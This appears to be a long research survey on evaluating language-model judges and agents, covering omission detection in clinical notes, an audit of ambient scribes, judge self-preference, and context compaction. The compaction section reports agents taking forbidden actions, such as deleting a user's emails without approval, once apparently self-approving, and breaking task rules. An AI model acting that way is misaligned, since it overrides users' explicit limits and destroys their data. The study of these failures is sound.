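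One of the authors, a physician, also judged ten notes on which the pipeline and the best whole-note judge had disagreed. The physician didn't know which had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. In six of the ten, the pipeline had found a missing fact, such as a clindamycin allergy, that the other judge had missed. This is encouraging, but ten notes is a small sample and the physician had helped design the study.

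Stronger evidence comes from 261 notes by three commercial scribes, with no planted errors. An earlier review had verified omissions in 87 of these notes and found nothing wrong with the other 174. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87, and in 34 of those it apparently named the same missing fact as the review, judging by the overlap in wording.

The thresholds did not carry over to these notes. The pipeline flagged 22.4% of the notes that had passed the review, and the single call flagged 44.2%. Some of these flags may be correct, because real notes tend to lack several facts and the review could have missed some. With a lower threshold, the single call found 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the others. Fox and colleagues did not readjust the pipeline. A clinic would therefore have to set the threshold using its own notes that someone had already checked.

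### A fact that survives somewhere else

Neither method can handle the third row of the clindamycin example, where the allergy is missing from its own section but the plan still mentions it. The pipeline found none of the 57 omissions of this kind. The single call found 4, or 7%, which is about its false-alarm rate.

For the pipeline, this result follows largely from what the model is asked to check. The two-step version of the checking prompt instructs the model to accept a fact recorded "in an unexpected section of the note", so a model that finds the allergy in the plan and marks it as present has followed its instructions.

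It is debatable whether such a note is deficient because, as with omissions generally, that depends on who will use the note and how. Fox and colleagues point out that in 55 of the 61 cases they built, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the deleted one. A pharmacist who looks only at the allergy list would miss it. But in 37 of the 61, the fact was still in the assessment or the plan, which a doctor taking over the patient would probably read.

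Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, so that a missing entry under "Allergies" counts as an omission even if the plan mentions the allergy. They haven't tested this. The method would require a list of which facts belong in which section, and a checker that followed the list rigidly might flag many notes that readers find clear.

### Why omissions are harder to find

Fox and colleagues argue that judges miss omissions because an omission leaves no text in the note to check. A judge can compare an invented allergy with the transcript, but it can't find a missing allergy by checking only what the note says.

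They take this idea partly from *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. The best of 14 models, all from early 2025 or before, reached an average F1 of 71.2%, although a short program could solve the task perfectly. Three of the models were also asked to find added lines. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes, and their scores were 56.9% lower on average when the lines were missing.

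Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss omissions because of how they process text. They reason that a model's attention mechanism can draw on any earlier passage, but removed text leaves no passage to draw on. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and two weaker models had even larger relative gains.

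These results fit the explanation without proving it. The marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows where each gap is, which would help any reader. The comparison with added lines isn't quite fair, because those lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and would stand out in a poem. The missing lines were also exact deletions, whereas a judge of clinical notes has to notice that a fact is missing from a text that rewords everything.

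Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar asymmetry when models reviewed answer keys, such as a list of all the words in a set that contain a double letter. The reviewers noticed a wrongly included item six to seven times as often as a missing one. In a comparison that subtracted false alarms on correct keys, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for wrongly included items and 9 for missing ones, and the rate for missing items was not clearly different from zero. Chen and colleagues explain this difference by the task, without appealing to attention. A reviewer can question an included item directly, but has to work out the correct answer independently to find a missing one.

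If that were the whole problem, giving the judge a list of the facts should solve it. Fox and colleagues tried this on the unseen consultations by adding the pipeline's list to the prompt of a judge that scored the whole note. The table shows paired discrimination on omissions.

| What the judge did | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the whole note | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Scored the whole note, with a list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 | 0.699 |
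| Gave a separate verdict on each listed fact | 0.786 | Not tested here |

The list of facts alone closed about a third of the gap between 0.570 and 0.786. Most of the improvement came from making the judge answer separately for each fact. So judges miss omissions only partly because an omission leaves nothing in the note to point to. Even when it has the facts, a judge that must give one overall score apparently doesn't check them all, or doesn't let one missing fact affect the score. A judge that rated several general qualities of the note, each with an open question, scored only 0.568 on the main test set, so asking more questions isn't enough either.

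Evidence about people could help separate the two explanations. If omissions are inherently harder to find, as Chen and colleagues argue, people should miss them more often than other errors, but they needn't if the cause is the attention mechanism. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This is only weak evidence for a cause specific to models, because the physicians had no source document and had to rely on their own idea of what a good reply should contain, and because a message to a patient is much shorter and simpler than a clinical note. Nobody has yet given physicians the same transcripts and flawed notes as the model judges.

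## An audit of three clinical note-taking products: how the reviewer sets the error rate

Fox and colleagues tried out their omission checkers on commercial notes from a wider audit by the same team. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) counted errors of every kind in notes from three ambient scribes, then measured how much the count depended on the models doing the counting.

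They ran 142 consultations through the products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. Of these, 57 were recorded British consultations with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American ones, and the team wrote the other 40. Scribe A wrote two notes for each consultation, in different formats, bringing the total to 565.

### How an error entered the count

Claude Opus 5 compared each note with its transcript twelve times. In eleven of the passes it looked for one kind of error per pass, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to go further.

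Two models, Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each candidate using the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject a candidate if they could defend doing so at all. Both rejected 4,663 candidates and both upheld 423. A third model, GPT-5.4, settled the 812 on which they disagreed and upheld 195.

That left 618 findings in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent about 265 separate mistakes, because several passes could report the same one. The five largest groups make up more than half of the findings.

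| Failure | Findings | Separate errors (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 47 | 33 | Cetraben, a skin cream, becomes cetirizine, an antihistamine |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Working diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 | The note gives the advice for gastroenteritis but never mentions the illness |
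| Invented calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes 9 August 2026 |
| Examination that never happened | 42 | 13 | 10 | A telephone call produces physical findings |

In one of the telephone calls, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section that described the rash. The next clinician to read it would assume that a colleague had seen the rash, when the description had come from the patient.

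All the findings in one smaller group come from a single missed correction. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a kind of splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the products recorded the spica as treatment given.

Some of the 31.3% rate reflects the set-up. The products had no patient records, which in a clinic would often supply the patient's name and sex. A scribe in a clinic can also legitimately work out the date of "yesterday". Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The original rate ranged from 21.3% for Scribe A to 42.3% for Scribe C, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products. Scribe A received transcripts while the other two received audio, and Scribe B replaces Scribe C as the worst when invented identities and dates are excluded.

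### One changed instruction

To find out how much the review affected the error rate, Fox and colleagues sampled 115 notes with 1,295 candidate errors. They had Opus 5 review the candidates again with the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction. The original, strict instruction ended with "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain." The lenient one included the question "would you flag this back to the person who wrote it?" and allowed errors that were minor or arguable to count. The audit had also stored each model's verdicts, so they could calculate what either model would have reported alone.

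| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

An auditor could therefore report that 28% of these notes contain an error, or that 97% do, from the same notes, candidates and model. The lenient review kept all 134 findings that the strict panel had upheld in the sample and added 889 more. A documentation company saw the same effect in a study that Fox and colleagues cite. The share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported.

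The strict instruction affects some kinds of error far more than others. Across the whole audit, the panel upheld 32.2% of the candidate errors in doses and measurements, which a model can check by comparing two numbers. It upheld only 6.1% of the candidate omissions and 5.2% of the candidates for text under the wrong heading, because the reviewer has to decide what the note should contain. In the sample, changing from the strict to the lenient instruction raised the share upheld for misplaced text from 4.3% to 88.5%.

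This makes published audits hard to compare. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings here, against 54% to 86% of the errors in the earlier audits. They would have been the largest category if the panel had upheld them as often as it upheld invented content. Like the omission pipeline, the panel did not count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note. A model reread 40 of the rejected omissions and attributed 10 of the rejections to this rule.

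Adding GPT-5.5 and the tiebreak to Opus 5 raised the share of candidates upheld by one percentage point, which could be chance. The second opinion had more effect on which errors counted. The panel upheld 38 candidates that Opus 5 had rejected and rejected 25 that Opus 5 had upheld. The share of notes with an upheld error stayed at 27.8% only because five notes left that group and five others joined it. The result also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. If the audit had counted every error that either model upheld, at least 54.8% of the notes would have had one. Extra reviewers also don't always make a panel more accurate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), removing any one of six members from a panel of nine judges made it more accurate.

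Searching and reviewing all 565 notes cost about $530 in model calls, so an auditor can easily afford to review the candidates under two instructions and publish both error rates.

### What the clinicians accepted

A physician co-author judged 30 items without knowing the panel's verdicts, with access to the full note and transcript for each. The panel had upheld 21 of the items as findings, and the physician agreed with 20 of those. The panel had rejected the other nine, but the physician judged all nine to be genuine failures.

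A second clinician, who had no part in the study, then judged 16 new items, 12 upheld findings and 4 rejected candidates, and agreed with every decision. Few of the 618 findings are therefore likely to be spurious, although samples this small can't rule out that about a quarter are.

The 13 rejected candidates weren't typical, because they came from a group of 1,697 that the panel had rated highly important but rejected anyway, for instance because it saw them as normal documentation practice. But if clinicians would accept even half of that group, the number of findings would rise from 618 to about 1,470. The strict instruction makes each finding more trustworthy but leaves out many errors that a clinician would want corrected, so 31.3% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many notes contain errors.

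Alternatively, the clinicians may simply tend to agree with any error that someone points out to them. Between them, they accepted 45 of 46 items, and the sample included no claims known to be false.

In a separate session, the physician author reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected, considered eight of the rejections fair, and abstained on the other two. This seems to conflict with the earlier nine out of nine, but the physician saw only part of the note for most of these items and answered a narrower question, which was whether the study should have counted the omission rather than whether it was a genuine failure. People's answers may depend on the wording as much as the models' did, but we can't confirm this from the two sessions because they used different candidates.

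The clinicians also graded how serious the errors were. The physician author gave 16 of the 20 accepted findings the same grade as the models and rated the other four as more serious. The independent clinician matched the models on 9 of 12 and rated the other three as less serious. In a further test on 20 facts from the omission benchmark, the physician author matched 14. Grades never differed by more than one step in any of these checks.

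### Do judges favour their own family?

The gap between 27.8% and 54.8% is a difference in strictness, since Opus 5 rejected 90.6% of the candidates and GPT-5.5 rejected 81.3%. The audit's records show no sign that the models favoured their own family's verdicts. Opus 5 was the stricter reviewer even though it had proposed all the candidates, and when the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 sided with Opus 5 over the other OpenAI model in 531 of 812 cases. But the products are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether either reviewer was judging notes from its own model family, which it might have judged more leniently.

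Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found clear favouritism in a medical setting. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. A model's own answer might simply be better, so they compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

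All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference (1.26), and showing the models' names slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions. Hiding names therefore does little to prevent this bias. The judges may be responding to a familiar style.

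The choice of measure also affects whether a judge seems to favor its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also judged its answers the best, which accounts for most of that preference. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' views, so we don't know which judges were closer to the clinical truth.

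Other studies find less self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, reports only modest leniency towards models from a judge's own family after adjusting for each judge's strictness. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable preference for a judge's own model in its data. It also cites a comparison of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

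A simple way to check whether a judge in an existing evaluation favors its own model is to remove that judge's verdicts and see whether the model's score falls. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *FPCO-Dialog*, a study of how 20 models respond when a user repeatedly misdescribes an image. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models tested and were also the judges, and each final score was the average of their verdicts. Without its own verdicts, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.2939 to 0.2886 and Gemini's rose from 0.5880 to 0.5906, and no model changed rank.

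These figures imply that GPT-5.4 scored itself about 1.1 percentage points higher than Gemini scored it. But GPT-5.4 also scored the models about 0.9 points higher overall than Gemini did, so only about 0.2 points could be self-preference.

This is probably because the judges only had to decide whether a reply corrected the user's mistake, which left little room for taste. They agreed 97.3% of the time. Checking whether a dose in a note matches the transcript is a similar task. Deciding whether an omission matters is closer to ranking answers by quality, and using a reviewer from the same model family as the scribe is riskier there. A test based on ranks can also miss a small bias. *AlienBench* (2026), which also found no change in rank, points out that scores can shift without changing the order.

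### From the share flagged to the share at fault

Suppose a clinic's checker flags 10% of its notes. The share of faulty notes could be much higher or lower, because the checker misses some faulty notes and flags some sound ones. Let f be the share flagged, p the true share of faulty notes, r the checker's recall and a its false-alarm rate. The flagged notes are the faulty ones it catches plus the sound ones it flags by mistake:

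f = r × p + a × (1 − p)

Subtracting a from both sides gives f − a = (r − a) × p, and therefore

p = (f − a) / (r − a)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and estimates r and a from a calibration set, which is a set of texts that people have already labelled.

The fact-listing pipeline from the omission study had a recall of 0.246 and a false-alarm rate of 0.027. If it flags 10% of a clinic's notes, the share of notes that lack a fact, p, is (0.10 − 0.027) / (0.246 − 0.027), or one third. In a batch of 1,000 notes, 333 would lack a fact. The pipeline would flag 82 of those and 18 of the other 667, or 100 in total.

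### When the correction fails

The formula works only if r is larger than a, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the two are close. The best ordinary judge in the omission study flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones. At those rates, the formula estimates that 28% of notes are faulty if the judge flags 7% of them, and 83% if it flags 8%.

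A checker that flags nothing, as the food-ordering agent's test system did in one batch, doesn't help either, because f is then zero and the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the recall. Zhang and colleagues add that the units have to match. Their recall figure is based on recurring patterns of defects, so it can't properly be used to correct a share of flagged turns.

The error rates must also hold for the texts being checked, and the pipeline's rates did not hold for the commercial notes. The pipeline flagged 84 of the 261 notes (32.2%). With the error rates from the planted omissions, the formula gives an impossible estimate that 135% of the notes lack a fact. The strict panel had found omissions in a third of them.

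Even with the right error rates, p is only the share of notes that whoever labelled the calibration set would call faulty. The correction can't show whether 28% or 97% better describes the sampled notes.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive how far off the estimate will be when a checker moves to another system. If r and a are the rates from calibration, and r\* and a\* are the rates on the new system's transcripts, then

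error in p = [p × (r\* − r) + (1 − p) × (a\* − a)] / (r − a)

Suppose two scribes each leave a fact out of a third of their notes. The pipeline's usual rates hold for the first, but the second handles longer consultations, where the pipeline's recall is only 15%. The pipeline will flag 6.8% of the second scribe's notes, from which the formula will estimate an omission rate of about 19%. The second scribe will look much better than the first only because its omissions are harder to find.

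This can happen even if the checker treats identical transcripts identically, because different systems produce different transcripts. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes on the shortest third of the transcripts but only 18% to 48% on the longest third, although harder tasks could explain part of the drop. In a simulation with four agents, the correction with fixed rates never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts, and for the worst-affected agent it was off by an average of 24.5 percentage points.

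The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the new system's own transcripts. In the simplest version, a checker flags 100 of a clinic's 1,000 notes, and clinicians read 100 notes chosen at random. If the clinicians find 33 faulty notes in that sample and the checker had flagged 10 of the same 100, the clinic adds the difference of 23 percentage points to the 10% flagged overall and estimates that 33% of its notes are faulty. The method needs no assumption about the checker's error rates. A more elaborate version kept the average error in the four-agent simulation below 0.3 points.

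When the checker misses three-quarters of the faulty notes, most of the information comes from the clinicians. The margin of error in this example is about plus or minus 9 percentage points, hardly better than the 100 readings would give alone. Ameur and colleagues also treat the human labels as correct. The clinicians in the scribe audit accepted all 13 of the rejected errors in their two main sessions, so the people who label such a sample need a written standard as much as the models do.

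## Compressed memory in long sessions

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its *context window*. When a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software compacts it by replacing earlier text with a summary. The agent then often has only this summary of its earlier work, and it acts on the summary without checking it.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the procedure that most coding agents follow:

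1. The software adds every user message, model reply and tool result to a running history, and sends the whole history to the model at each step.
2. When the history fills a set share of the context window, for example 95%, the software asks a model to summarise it.
3. The summary replaces the history. Some agents also delete old tool results first, which can put off the need for a summary.
4. The session continues from the summary, and new messages accumulate after it.
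5. At the next compaction, the model summarises a text that already contains the previous summary.

The software usually stores the full transcript too, but summarising it again for every question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token session would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5 and take about 26 minutes.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

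Suppose a user goes through 20 emails and tells an assistant which ones to keep. There are 2²⁰ possible selections, or about a million. If the summary has room for only ten yes-or-no marks, it can take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, forms, so at least one form must stand for 1,024 or more selections. Any two of these selections differ on at least one email. If the user later asks about that email, the assistant will give the same answer in both cases because it has the same summary, and the answer will be wrong in one of them.

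Tirmazi and colleagues make this argument exact using communication complexity, a branch of computer science that studies how much information two parties must exchange to solve a problem. In their version, Alice knows the history and sends Bob one message, and Bob has to answer a question that Alice hasn't seen. Compaction is the same problem, with the summariser as Alice and the model that continues the session as Bob. The shortest summary that lets the model answer a given set of questions within a given error rate is therefore exactly as long as the shortest message Alice could send.

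One of their examples concerns an agent that records which software packages a project uses. A user may later ask whether the project uses any package on a list of unsafe ones. That list could consist of any single package, so the summary must preserve the whole set of packages used. If the project uses 1,000 packages out of about a million (2²⁰), this takes at least 1,000 × log₂(2²⁰ / 1,000), or about 10,000 bits. A plain list takes 20,000 bits, so even a perfect summary could save no more than about half the space.

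Accepting occasional errors may not help much. A Bloom filter is a compact table that matches every recorded item but sometimes also matches one that wasn't recorded. If it wrongly matches 1% of unrecorded packages, a question about 100 of them will produce at least one false match 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

These lower limits hold for any model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a real model can write the ideal summary or use it. It also assumes that whoever picks the question hasn't seen the summary, and it covers only one compaction, although later ones can only discard more. In a case study, Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be whether an item was among them. The answers were close to random guesses and much worse than those of a Bloom filter of the same size. The gap shows how far an ordinary summary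 can be from the best possible one, although few real sessions depend on 15,000 arbitrary items.

The theory doesn't explain why a summary loses any particular short fact. A summary can't answer every question about a long history, but "don't delete anything until I confirm" takes only a few words. If a summary omits that instruction, the summariser has used the space for something else.

### An instruction lost from an inbox

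In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool, and only that instruction barred it from deleting emails.

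The software compacted each of 20 sessions once, at 100,000 tokens, and then sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which approved a deletion. Wang and colleagues continued each compacted session five times, with a different phrase each time, which gave 100 sessions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it (8%). These percentages are less precise than they look because the 100 sessions used only 20 different summaries, of which only 5 kept the instruction. At least one summary that omitted the instruction also altered the task, from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

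When the first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Because an agent can break a rule that is still in its context, Wang and colleagues measure separately whether an instruction survives compaction and whether the model follows it.

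### Testing the text and testing the behaviour

Wang and colleagues' evaluation suite, CONPACT, covers side constraints, their term for instructions about how to carry out a task that continue to apply in later turns, such as showing a draft before sending any email. They wrote 15 of these and inserted each into 50 long histories for each of three settings: chat, tool use and online research.

In the retention test, GPT-5.4 receives one instruction and the compacted history, and answers yes or no to whether a reader could recover the instruction from that history, even if the wording has changed. It is prompted to ignore whether the assistant obeyed the instruction.

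The compliance test probes behaviour by adding a new request after the compacted history and offering the model two responses, one of which breaks the user's earlier instruction. For example, the user may have asked to approve every message before the agent sends it. The new request is "Email Sarah and let her know I'll be late", and the model chooses between showing a draft and sending the email.

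A model will often choose the compliant response without having seen the instruction, by habit or by luck. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance with no instruction) / (compliance with the instruction added after compaction − compliance with no instruction)

When gpt-oss-120b compacted the tool-use histories using a general prompt from Anthropic, compliance was 58.5%. Compliance was 46.1% when the history had never contained the instruction, and 98.3% when the instruction came right after the summary. Effective retention was therefore (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1), or 23.8%. The instruction itself survived in 18.5% of these summaries.

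Compaction causes only part of this shortfall. Even with the full history, compliance was 65.1%, which would correspond to an effective retention of about 36%. The model often failed to apply an instruction it had read 100,000 tokens earlier. But the multiple-choice format may understate the effect of compaction. Wang and colleagues also tested six of the instructions by letting the model reply or call tools freely. Where the outcome was clear enough to judge, the model complied 73.4% of the time with the full history and 31.8% after compaction, which is only slightly more than the 27.8% with no instruction.

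### What the 17% average conceals

The compactors in CONPACT retained 17% of the instructions on average, but individual results ranged from 0% to 98%. The table shows some of these percentages. The agent in the inbox incident used the "constraints" prompt, which has a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
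| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, constraints prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, constraints prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The average includes two methods that don't write summaries and retain almost nothing. Without them it is 23%. The chat results are also hard to generalise from, because each chat history joins about 128 separate conversations. The inserted instruction begins "For the rest of this session", so it should still apply, but real users rarely make one rule cover that many conversations. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 instructions that already existed in GitHub issues, and the best compactor kept 28.6% of them, so the low scores are not just a product of the artificial histories.

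In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the histories grew to 100,000. The summaries grew much less. Those by gpt-oss-120b with the general prompt went from 672 tokens to 857, so each token of summary had to cover nearly eight times as much history.

The position of the instruction matters too. The table gives retention in percent for gpt-oss-120b with the constraints prompt, in the tool-use setting.

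| Length of history | Instruction at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens | 59 | 70 | 81 |
| 100,000 tokens | 36 | 57 | 80 |

Halving the history improved results only for the two instruction positions before the end. The request for a summary comes after the history, so a shorter history brings those positions closer to the request, while an instruction at the end is close to it at either length. Users tend to set rules at the start of a session, which is the worst place for them. Repeating an instruction helps up to about ten times, with little further gain after 30.

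### Keeping the instructions in a separate list

Wang and colleagues got much better results by keeping lasting instructions in a separate list instead of relying on the summariser to preserve them. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks whether the message contains an instruction meant to last beyond the current task. If so, it adds a one-sentence version to the list, with a short quotation as evidence. At compaction, the software attaches the list to the end of the summary.

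The list contained 90.3% of the inserted instructions in chat, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research, and compliance rose to 93–96%. Telling the summariser to preserve every standing instruction was much less effective, raising retention on the chat histories from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. The likely reason, as with omissions in clinical notes, is that the small model answers one narrow question about one short message, while the summariser has to find the instruction among everything else in the session.

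The test may overstate how well the extractor works. "For the rest of this session" is the kind of phrase its prompt tells it to look for, but users often don't state a rule's scope. The scores also reflect only whether the inserted instruction is on the list, so an extractor that recorded too many passing requests as permanent rules would score just as well. As described, the extractor adds instructions and skips duplicates but has no step for removing an instruction. If a user says "don't delete anything yet" and later approves the deletions, the agent could still refuse.

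### Why the judge agreed so well with people

CONPACT's retention judge agreed with a human annotator on all 50 summaries they both labelled. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreed with the judge on 98.5% of 1,985 summaries (Cohen's kappa 0.926). Model judges with open-ended prompts missed most omissions in the clinical notes, but the CONPACT judge was told which item to look for. It received the exact instruction and a text of typically a few hundred words, and only had to say whether the text contained the instruction, not decide what the summary ought to contain. One annotator and 50 examples are weak evidence of perfect agreement, since a true agreement rate of 94% could still produce 50 matches out of 50 by chance.

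Model judges and humans agree less often when an item can be partly preserved. *LANTERN* (Subramani, 2026) describes a program that archives every turn of a conversation and, after compaction, retrieves the passages most likely to be useful. A model judge then checked whether each of a set of facts from the original conversation, such as settings, commands and decisions, was in the retrieved text. It matched the human verdict in 91 of 100 cases (kappa 0.81), about as closely as the two human annotators matched each other (kappa 0.78). In six of the nine disagreements, the text contained only part of the fact, and in the other three the judge missed a paraphrase.

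Real users' instructions can be even harder to judge. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether summaries of real coding sessions preserved 269 instructions. Both judges knew which instructions to look for, but their agreement was only 0.68 (kappa). Judges can disagree about an instruction to work through a plan in order and pause between phases, because a summary can preserve part of it in several ways. This is less of a problem with an instruction like "use metric, not imperial", which is either kept or lost. Knowing the item therefore makes a judge's task much easier, but high agreement also requires items that are clear-cut.

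### Asking questions of the compacted memory

A model may fail to use a fact that its memory contains. Evaluators can detect this failure by asking the model *probe questions* about the original session, which it answers from the compacted version.

Subramani asked four models 137 questions each. They answered 36.3% correctly without LANTERN's retrieved passages and 44.7% with them. In a larger test, the judge had found 76% to 78% of the facts in the retrieved text, depending on the version of the program. The two tests cover different numbers of conversations, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that having a fact in the context is often not enough for a model to answer correctly.

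Factory, a company that sells coding agents, used probe questions to compare its own compaction method with those of two competitors. Its method scored 3.70 out of 5, Anthropic's 3.44 and OpenAI's 3.35. Factory has a conflict of interest, since it ran the test and sells the winning product. A company that designs both a memory and the test for it can favour the kinds of fact that its memory keeps, even unintentionally, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The finding that no method came close to full marks is easier to believe, because it reflects badly on Factory too.

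Probe questions also remind the model of the facts they ask about, a problem that careful scoring can't remove. An agent asked "What did the user say about deleting emails?" might find the instruction in its summary but overlook it when told to keep going. CONPACT's probes avoid this by requesting an action without mentioning the rule.

### Good scores with missing rules

Salle and colleagues found that repeated compaction often doesn't make agents worse at their tasks, even though it loses so much. They ran coding agents on three demanding benchmarks and varied the context length that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the two GPT models compacted 15 and 28 times per run on average, and at the highest only once or twice. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. But on PaperBench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers,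 the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

Meanwhile, later summaries omitted more of the task's rules. On ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild an existing program under three rules: it may not copy the original, it may not use the internet, and its version has to be original work. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarisation prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Once a rule is missing from one summary, the model has nothing to copy it from when it writes the next. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

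Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the agent can recover. Its code and notes are in files it can reread to work out what it was building and how far it had got, but the rules were only in the conversation. The real coding sessions fit this explanation. Their summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Overall, the summaries kept 81% of instructions, compared with CONPACT's 17%. These averages don't conflict, because the real sessions contain many instructions about the product and were produced with different software and models.

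How much harm the missing rules did is less clear. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that omitted it and 0.3% of those that kept it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again, and 26 of 137 preserved ones (p = 0.28). Ten of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction. The effect was clearer in the inbox experiment, probably because the task itself led straight to the forbidden action. Most rules come up less often, and half of the dropped instructions in the real sessions never became relevant again. A dropped rule is therefore best treated as a risk that depends on what the agent does next. A benchmark that scores only the finished product can't measure that risk.

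### Damage from repeated rewriting

From the second compaction on, a model is rewriting its own earlier summary. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from Microsoft, shows that repeated rewriting can corrupt a document even when nobody asks for a shorter text. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each editing task comes with its reverse. For example, the model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Ten round trips make 20 interactions, and because the result can be compared with the original, nobody has to write correct answers.

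To measure the damage, Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each field that splits a document into parts and compares them with the parts of the original. A recipe is scored on its ingredients (40%), steps (40%) and tips (20%). Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't. The table shows the percentage of the original that survived.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
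|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
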